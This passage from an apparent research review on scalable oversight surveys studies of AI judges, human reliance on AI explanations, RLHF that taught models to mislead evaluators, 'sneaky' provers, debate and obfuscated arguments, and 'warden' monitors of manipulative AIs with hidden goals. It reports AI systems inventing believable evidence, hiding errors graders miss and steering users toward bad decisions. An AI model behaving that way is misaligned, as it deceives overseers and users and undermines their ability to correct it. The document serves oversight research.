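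The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. That figure is hard to interpret because a model could have good reasons that the experts didn't mention. A verdict also counts as right here if it matches the experts' preference, which isn't always a matter of fact. And a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. Comparing models is more informative, since o3 and o3-mini agreed with the experts' verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini recovered only about half as many of their points.

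Training can widen this gap. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for choosing the response that experts preferred, the share of expert points it recovered fell from 25% to 21%. Reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% of the total to 62%. The researchers then used a reward that required both:

reward = (score for matching the experts' reasons) × (1 if the verdict matches, otherwise 0)

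With this reward, the judge recovered 37% of the points and gave more accurate verdicts. On JudgeBench, a difficult test covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the larger of two judges trained this way was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the same model trained on verdicts alone. Rewarding only the reasons failed, because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them. On creative writing, the combined reward raised the share of recovered points by only about one percentage point. Much of what the judge learned about giving reasons therefore did not carry over to a new kind of task.

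This matters even to an overseer who cares only about verdicts. A judge that accepts headings without checking them will do well as long as the headings are true, and a test on existing answers won't reveal the weakness. If developers use that judge to train an AI, the AI can earn the same approval by writing "Under 100 Characters" above an advertisement of any length.

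## People judging wrong answers that AI argues for

Before language models could act as judges, many experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. But in every study that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* where the figures allowed a comparison, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with that AI more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not it helped them judge its advice.

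### Explanations and acceptance

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people. Their 1,626 participants decided whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw only its recommendation and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanations for reviews were highlighted phrases. For logic questions, the researchers supplied short arguments, including a logical-sounding one for each wrong answer the AI recommended.

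On beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than the AI alone or unaided people. When an explanation of the recommended answer was added, they were right 88% of the time. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, these explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

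Book reviews were an exception. Explanations raised people's accuracy by about 5 percentage points on reviews the AI got wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught participants to rely on the AI less.

Recent experiments with language models have mostly found the same pattern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate or their confidence better calibrated. Fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive than when they were neutral or absent. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives the rates separately for right and wrong advice:

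| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| People overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The increase in following correct advice was statistically clear, but the small fall in overriding wrong advice could have been chance. Assuming everyone who didn't override wrong advice followed it, d′ (how well people told right advice from wrong) rose from 0.27 to 0.35, both very low values. The experiment could not distinguish a change that small from no change.

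The kind of explanation may affect whether people accept wrong answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested explanations for automated fact-checking that quoted the relevant evidence and described how it supported the AI's verdict. People relied on wrong verdicts no more with these explanations than with none. Earlier fact-checking studies found that fluent summaries could persuade people of false conclusions. Readers can check quoted evidence, but an AI could still mislead them by quoting selectively.

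### Training on human approval

None of those experiments trained an AI to win people's approval. Developers commonly do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF.

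They used small models that are now well out of date. On one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, but at around 5,000 tokens it was too long for most people to read in that time. On the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

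The researchers computed the training reward automatically instead of asking the evaluators for it. For the stories, they used a reward model trained either on people's verdicts about similar arguments or on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people checking programs tend to write simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
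|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. With the first kind of reward, evaluators judged the story answers less accurately than chance. These evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence they invented was more believable. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

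The result at first seemed to show that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found two serious problems with the story task. The code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, so the model could rarely work out the right answer. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could not determine whether an answer was right.

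Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the model on the other story reward. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say many developers have to shorten texts in training. Wen and colleagues also say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, because people with limited time can't check long documents either.

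The critics make a convincing case that the story experiments are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. The programming result is stronger evidence. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this and similar flaws explained most of the programming result. They accept the general risk, and note that training on users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in deployed systems.

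The disputed design is still informative for scalable oversight, because a reward model that grades an argument without seeing the story is in much the same position as the finance ministry's official, who can't see whether the country will default. The most relevant experiment would give the full story to the AI but not to the grader. Chandna and colleagues restored the story to both at once, so they did not test whether an AI that could find the right answer would still learn to mislead a grader that couldn't.

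### Checking that increased confidence in wrong answers

Three minutes is little time to check an argument. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports one study that allowed more time and another that also allowed online research. The researchers told participants that the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so most participants knew little about the subjects.

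In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, and the AI's answer was right on exactly three of them. Participants guessed first and then questioned the AI, spending about seven minutes on each question. Their initial guesses were right 55% of the time. After talking to the AI, those who saw no other arguments were right 69% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer.

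The second study gave 106 people 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model.

| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| The same, with GPT-4's list of points to check | 73% |
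| Ten people with online research only | 73% |

Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. They moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so the research helped somewhat, but not enough to do better than accepting every answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. People expected the AI to be right, and may have grown more confident in its conclusion whenever they confirmed any of its claims. Most of those claims could be true even if the conclusion was false. Suppose 90% of the checkable claims in rationales for right answers are true, compared with 80% in rationales for wrong answers. If an answer starts with a 75% chance of being right, confirming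 one claim should raise that chance only to 77%, while finding one false claim should lower it to 60%. An official who confirms that the AI copied the bond schedule correctly therefore learns very little about the 15%, although the work may feel reassuring.

This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. Online sources may also mislead people on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, even if they never see its answer. A large group researching without the AI could help separate these explanations, but only ten people did so, and their results varied widely. Two were right on 90% and 88% of the questions, more than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others were right on only 50% and 58%.

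The overall accuracy is in line with other research. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The pairs generally did better than either alone only when the person was more accurate than the AI.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using an AI assistant did better than both the AI alone and unaided people. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to be right. People may have succeeded by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the AI's answers to the rest. That strategy will help less as AI models become able to answer nearly every question their overseers can.

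An AI's reliability can make its mistakes more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a helpful track record made AI advisers more persuasive but had no effect on how persuasive human advisers were. True claims were also more persuasive than false ones, most clearly when the adviser was human.

### Selecting for errors the overseer misses

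As Bowkis and colleagues warn, training an AI on an overseer's approval removes the errors the overseer notices and leaves the rest. This can make grades less informative even if the overseer judges every kind of answer as well as before and the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The AI replaces some low-graded answers with right ones, but it may replace others with wrong answers whose faults are harder to notice, because these earn the same grades as right answers.

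Suppose an overseer gives a high grade to 90% of right answers, 10% of wrong answers with noticeable faults, and 90% of wrong answers with hidden faults. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical answers before training and under two possible outcomes of training. In both outcomes, training removes 90% of the answers with noticeable faults. In the good outcome, right answers replace all of them. In the mixed outcome, 100 of the replacements are wrong answers with hidden faults.

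| | Before training | After: good outcome | After: mixed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 870 | 770 |
| Wrong, noticeable fault | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong, hidden fault | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Answers graded high | 660 | 876 | 876 |
| Wrong answers graded high | 120 | 93 | 183 |
| Share of wrong answers graded high | 30% | 72% | 80% |
| Correlation of grade with correctness | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

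The correlation collapses even when training only corrects mistakes, so a fall in the correlation doesn't show that training has made the AI worse.

The overseer can't use the grades to tell which of the two outcomes has occurred, because 876 answers get a high grade in both. But in the mixed outcome the overseer accepts 183 wrong answers, almost twice as many as in the good outcome and more than before training. A low grade also becomes a poor reason to reject an answer. In the mixed outcome, 62% of low-graded answers are right, up from 18% before training, because so few answers with noticeable faults are left.

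This selection would produce the rise in false acceptance that Wen and colleagues found, even if their evaluators' ability to spot each kind of fault never changed. Real training could be worse than the example, because an AI might also learn to make noticeable faults harder to see.

### Training an AI to be checkable

The main reply is that developers can reward an AI for making its errors easy to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with primary-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, wrote solutions for a smaller one, the verifier, to check. The prover had about a thousand times the verifier's training compute. Ideally, the verifier would accept every correct solution from the prover (completeness) and reject every wrong solution from any similar prover, even one trying to fool it (soundness).

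The researchers trained the two models in alternating rounds. In each round, the verifier first learned to predict whether solutions were correct, using problems with known answers. The prover then learned to play two roles. In the helpful role it had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it had to write convincing wrong ones. If s is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch, the prover's reward was:

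- s, if s is positive and the solution fits the role
- −s, if s is positive and the solution does not fit the role
- −1, if s is zero or negative

Training on approval gives a convincing wrong solution a high reward, but here the helpful prover loses more reward for a wrong solution the more convincing it is. The sneaky solutions also became training examples for the next verifier, so a trick that worked in one round was less likely to work in the next.

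OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a word problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly but wrote that five times nine is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which made her father 75. A reader who checked only the multiplication would have missed the error in Shawna's age.

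The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, to test whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people. When the prover was trained only to get right answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes as on the starting model's solutions. When the prover was trained for checkability, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as the starting model's, although the prover now solved many more problems. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

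When the helpful prover was trained to be checkable as well as correct, its accuracy rose only about half as much as when it was trained for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the difference at 60% against 80%. They avoid most of this loss by having one model solve the problem and a "translator" rewrite the solution for the verifier without changing the answer. In their experiment with small models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, while a prover trained in roughly the original way was right 22.3% of the time. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

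A translator that keeps the solver's answer also keeps the solver's mistakes, and in this experiment 43% of the solver's answers were wrong. Kim and Lee's reward therefore penalises the translator for making a wrong answer convincing, but this requires knowing during training which answers are wrong.

Kirchner and colleagues' method also needs known answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. In one variant, they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, but still trained the verifier on known answers. The verifier became harder to fool, but a pilot study found no significant change in how accurately people judged the solutions. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover wrote accurate solutions that people found hard to check, and when it was ten thousand times smaller, training became unstable.

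Kirchner and colleagues hope that an AI trained to be checkable on problems with known answers will stay checkable on problems without them, but they used only one set of problems and didn't test this. Forecasting adds a difficulty that their mathematics problems lacked. If the country pays its debts, a badly argued forecast of a 2% chance of default will look better than a well-argued forecast of 15%. In a prover-verifier game that used the outcome as the known answer, the verifier would learn to score the 2% forecast higher.

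## Debate and critique: giving the judge an opposing argument

Prover-verifier games need known answers for training, and the ministry has none for its forecast. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method that needs only a judge. Developers train two AIs to argue against each other and reward whichever one the judge believes. Among the forecasters' explanations, low grades were more informative than high ones, perhaps because a serious fault is easier to recognise than excellence. An overseer can still miss a fault, but in a debate the opponent has an incentive to point it out.

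### How a debate works

Suppose the AI cites its three reports that the country's reserves are healthy, which imply a 96% chance of payment if they are independent. The debate might then go like this:

1. The opponent replies that all three reports repeat one press release, which would lower the chance to 75%.
2. The AI answers that the author of the third report also inspected the central bank's accounts. Two independent sources would each triple the odds of payment, giving 9 to 1, or 90%.
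3. The opponent has no further objection, so the official opens the third report and checks whether it describes an inspection.

The official might never have thought to compare the reports' sources, but can easily check one claim about one report. An official who stopped listening after the opponent's first reply would have settled on 75%. For this reason, the debate Irving and colleagues describe continues until one side has nothing left to say, even if the judge feels sure much earlier.

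Debate can also reduce how much the judge has to check. Suppose the AI adds up the payments due on 1,024 bonds and the opponent thinks the total is wrong. The AI has to give a total for each half of the list, and the opponent picks the half with the mistake. After ten rounds, one bond is left, and the official looks up one payment instead of 1,024. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count prime numbers. They prove that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. A judge who sees only one AI's answer can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

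Debate depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical question. The opponent has to find the flaw, and the judge has to recognise it. The judge also needs some evidence that neither side can fake. As they point out, nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. Whether a default will occur within five years is also unknown during the debate, so a debate can test the AI's reasons for its 15% estimate but can't reveal the outcome.

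### Judges who could not see the story

Human judges did well in the best-known early test with AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges two-choice questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters, versions of the now outdated GPT-4 Turbo, could read the story. They could quote from it, and software marked which quotes were genuine. In another condition, a single AI responded to questions and argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

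| What the judge had | Human judges correct | AI judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A single advocate | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

The judges had to choose one of two answers, so they couldn't have become more accurate just by being more suspicious. The debates must have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The judges' confidence was also a useful sign of whether they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them.

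More persuasive arguments also had different effects in debates than with a single advocate. The researchers had each AI write several arguments and kept the one that a grader model found most persuasive. With a single advocate, this selection made AI judges less accurate because it helped wrong answers more than right ones, whereas in debates it favored the right answers and improved accuracy. This is encouraging because training on approval had made wrong answers more convincing in other experiments, though selecting among drafts is much milder than training.

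However, hiding the story from the judges gave debate a large advantage. The judges started with almost no evidence, so they learned something new from any genuine quote. One side in a debate always has a reason to quote the decisive passage, while a single advocate for the wrong answer has a reason to leave it out. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many mistakes in an earlier experiment with human advocates occurred because the advocate obscured the evidence. Khan and colleagues also used only questions that every unhurried reader of the story had answered correctly, so the answer could always be found in the text.

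Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the quotes. In a separate test with an AI judge, accuracy was lowest when debaters could only argue, higher when they could argue and quote, and highest when they could only quote. The arguments seem to have mostly helped the side that was wrong. Debate's advantage largely disappears when the judge can see the same material as the debaters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that in such cases debate did not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge the question directly. These experiments are less informative about the ministry's official, who needs help weighing the evidence in the two pages.

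*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) adds a control by recording what judges believed beforehand. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy stayed about the same among those who heard a single expert (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve, so the nine-point gap between the groups afterwards is a more cautious estimate of the benefit than its sixteen-point gain.

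Weak AI judges may need a less adversarial format than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average when two AIs worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the supervised AI, but success fell in all four games as the supervised AI became stronger.

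### Errors that neither side can locate

In the bond example, the opponent had to know which half of the list contained the mistake. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often arrange an argument so that nobody knows where the mistake is.

Their simplest illustration uses a number hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, because it has no factors below some value X and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these statements is false, but can't say which without finding a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, and a judge who checks any small range will almost certainly find no factor in it.

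Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. They don't think this example would defeat a debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. But they had also run debates between people about physics problems, such as what happens to a melting iceberg, and as far as they could tell, every problem they studied allowed an obfuscated argument.

The dishonest debater picks a series of supporting claims, each of which is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong, ten independent claims of this kind will all be true only about one time in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). Yet each claim sounds reasonable, and neither debater knows which ones are false.

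The opponent can claim that a long argument contains an error somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could claim the same about a correct one. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random will find no error 90% of the time, and will then have the same evidence as a judge who checked ten steps of a sound argument. This problem is more basic than gullibility because even a perfectly careful judge would have it.

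Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if the debaters could find even a single flaw, if it had one, or if the argument would hold up despite several flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. For example, long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence even if the expert can't write out steps that a layperson could check one by one.

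One practical response is to let judges say when they can't tell. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) asked judges for probabilities and argues that debate could still be useful if judges report low confidence when a debate is confusing. That would avoid confident mistakes but leave the hard questions unanswered.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by giving the opponent an easier job. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each smaller claim is true, and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then pick one of these claims and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it gains an amount equal to the estimator's error, and if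 it is wrong, it loses that amount.

Suppose the prover's argument has ten parts, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 if that part is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average it gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

so hiding the error earns it nothing. But if all ten parts are true and the prover knows it, the same challenge always gains 0.1. (This is a simplified version. The full protocol repeats the process over several levels, with larger rewards at each one, and uses a human judgment only for the last and narrowest claim.)

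Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win and that an estimator with somewhat more computing power can stop a dishonest prover from benefiting, but only under several assumptions. The honest prover must be able to answer every smaller claim it relies on, and human judgments of the final claims must be correct. The prover must also divide its argument into only a few parts at a time, because the computation the estimator may need grows exponentially with the number of parts at each level.

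The most restrictive assumption is that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. A proof with 100 essential steps is much less stable, because one error destroys it. The protocol may reject such a proof even when it is correct, since it can't distinguish it from an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a reasonable price for safety. (Their own main theorem contained an error in an earlier version, which the July 2026 version corrects by changing the definition of stability.)

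This method might suit a forecast of default better than a proof if the forecast drew on many pieces of evidence, none of them decisive. The official would still have to judge the final claims, such as how much the election raises the risk. The theorem assumes but does not show that people would make these judgments correctly.

### Judges who were swayed by presentation

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested how easily the wording of a debate can influence the judge. They had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about one of four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both debaters had the full story and were told not to invent facts.

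The researchers wrote a plain debate for each story, then made 64 altered versions. In each, they rewrote one side's arguments to be wordier, use professional-sounding jargon, rely on logical fallacies or keep returning to the facts in its opening statement. They altered the right side and the wrong side equally often.

The changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues kept only alterations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and none away from it, so the techniques might have less effect in debates not selected this way.

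The judges' low accuracy is more worrying than the shift. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or about 52% overall, when guessing would give 50%. So they believed the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was truthful and 59% when that speaker was not. That is a d′ of about 0.1, which means they could hardly distinguish truthful first speakers from untruthful ones.

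Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between 63% and 41% to speaking order. But the order was fixed for each story, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. The study also had no group that judged without a debate, so it can't show whether the debates helped. The innocent suspects were the ones that readers of the original stories had most often suspected, so unaided judges could have done worse than 52%.

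Judges who mainly cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else who gave a reason, but most of this advantage came from one story. In that story, about a stolen necklace, marks left by shoe heels in a carpet pointed to the thief. Judges who cited physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, and the others in 4 of 16. In a story about a missing quarterback, those who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others (63% against 76%). An overseer who rewarded any mention of physical evidence would therefore have done well on the necklace story but gained nothing on the quarterback story. Confidence was no better a guide, since the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

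After giving their verdicts, 88 people correctly identified which side the researchers had altered. They had believed that side less often than other judges (48% against 63%), but they were no more accurate about the culprit (52% against 51%). Recognising the manipulation may have made them distrust that side without helping them work out who was guilty. Or they may have first rejected that side's argument for other reasons and then described it as biased.

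### Critics that name the error

An opponent can also criticise an answer without a debate. This gives the judge less to read, but the criticism is most useful if it identifies the real fault. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the invented language Lojban. Experts marked or described the errors. The researchers then asked AI models whether each solution was sound and, if not, what was wrong with it.

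The table shows the best model's result for each task. F1 combines the share of accepted solutions that were sound with the share of sound solutions that were accepted. A perfect score is 1.

| What the model was checking | Telling sound from flawed (F1) | Flawed cases where it named the error | The same, for human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam solutions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science solutions | 0.80 | 69% | |
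| Mathematics solutions | 0.87 | 87% | |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Flawed arguments that reached the right verdict on a program | | 40% | 26% |

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better. The human figures are also a modest standard, because the medical figure comes from a single clinician and the low figures for programs partly reflect experts disagreeing about what the error was.

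The last row matters most for critique. In these cases, an argument might be right that a program was broken but wrong about which part was at fault. If an AI critic made that mistake, an overseer who checked the part it blamed would find nothing wrong and might accept the broken program. As with proofs, a model could also recognize that work was flawed without locating the flaw. On the science solutions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed work from sound work, but worse at identifying the error.

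### An adviser that warns the user

A critic can also watch a conversation and warn the person privately. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people each made four decisions after talking to an AI, one of which was a choice between three investment funds. In half the conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. Some participants also received notes from a second AI, the "warden", which read the conversation but could not block anything.

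With a warden, the manipulative AIs got the decision they wanted 30.4% of the time, down from 65.4% without one. But people who talked to an honest AI also made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In hiring decisions, for example, the warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation.

A warden that only made people suspicious would also have reduced the success of both kinds of AI, so the question is whether it did so in the right proportion. If we count following the AI's advice as acceptance, then d′ rose unless people had made the right decision with an honest AI more than about 98% of the time before the warden was added. The researchers' simulations, in which AI models played the part of the user, allow a direct calculation from the adjusted success rates:

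| | Honest AI succeeded | Manipulative AI succeeded | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warden | 93.0% | 32.2% | 1.94 | −0.51 |
| Warden | 82.3% | 7.4% | 2.37 | +0.26 |

The warden made the simulated users much stricter and somewhat better at telling good advice from bad. The content of its warnings seems to have mattered, since manipulative AIs succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden explained its concerns than when it could only signal a risk. This fits the earlier finding that telling AI judges an explanation might be persuasive had almost no effect, because a general warning gives the judge nothing to check. The warden didn't have to be as capable as the manipulator. Manipulation succeeded in 13.5% of conversations with the weakest wardens and 10.8% with the strongest, compared with 34.7% with none. Wachowiak and colleagues caution that the simulated users followed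 the warden's advice more closely than people did.

This is better evidence of improved discriminability than the detective stories provide, but it concerns manipulation rather than error. In these conversations, the manipulative AI always pushed for a worse decision and the honest one supported the right decision, so a warden could identify bad advice by detecting pressure. If an honest AI misjudged the risk of default, it wouldn't use pressure or flattery, so the warden might have nothing to report.

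A critic that looked for mistakes instead would be closer to what the ministry needs, but an AI rewarded for objecting can raise an objection to any two pages about a country's debt. If its objections lead the official to reject 80% of badly judged forecasts and 75% of well-judged ones, d′ is only 0.17, and the critic has mostly made the official more reluctant to lend. The official could not tell this critic from a good one by reading its objections, because each would seem plausible.

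## When outcomes must still be checked

The ministry could learn whether a critic's objections were any good by following some of the forecasts until they resolved. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did the equivalent for research ideas. In an earlier study, experts graded written proposals for research on language models and preferred the ideas from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to those from human researchers.

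Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry the ideas out. They randomly assigned each researcher one idea on a topic the researcher had chosen, which gave 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers graded the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores are out of 10:

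| | AI ideas: on paper → after the experiments | Human ideas: on paper → after the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 → 4.7 | 4.9 → 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 → 3.9 | 4.4 → 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 → 4.1 | 4.8 → 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 → 3.4 | 4.6 → 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended up lower on all four, but with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

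Reviewers of the written proposals had often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers who had the results could see that the AI idea "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements, which the earlier reviewers had hardly mentioned. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist.

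Some proposals earned credit for work that nobody did. One AI-generated idea scored well for excitement partly because the plan was to have native speakers of several languages judge the results. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer then complained about the lack of human evaluation. Six AI-generated ideas lost a planned human evaluation this way, but excluding them did not change the study's conclusions.

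Grades given to the written ideas also poorly predicted how ideas from the same source would rank after the experiments. Overall scores before and after the experiments correlated at −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about −0.48 to 0.32 for AI ideas and −0.32 to 0.57 for human ideas. A strong relationship is unlikely for the AI ideas, but a modest one is possible for both groups. The later scores are also reviewers' opinions, although of finished experiments.

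*IdeaScientist* (2026) objects that carrying out ideas takes a lot of time and that the results depend on the implementer's skill as well as the idea's quality. Randomly assigning ideas to implementers helps with the second problem, and reviewers rated the two groups' projects almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. The time is harder to reduce, since testing a thousand ideas at 103 hours each would take about fifty years of full-time work.

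Experts also do badly when they only have to say which of two ideas will work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods from published papers and asked groups of five specialists which method in each pair had scored higher on a set of tests. The majority was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

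### What a grader gains by picking the best

A weak grade can still be useful if the overseer has many candidates to choose from. Suppose an AI writes n answers and the overseer picks the one with the highest grade. If grades and quality follow bell curves and correlate at r, a candidate whose grade is one standard deviation above average should be r standard deviations above average in quality. So

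expected gain = r × m(n)

where m(n) is the average height of the largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. For ten draws it is about 1.54. The table gives the gain in standard deviations of quality above the average candidate:

| Candidates | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | Perfect grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
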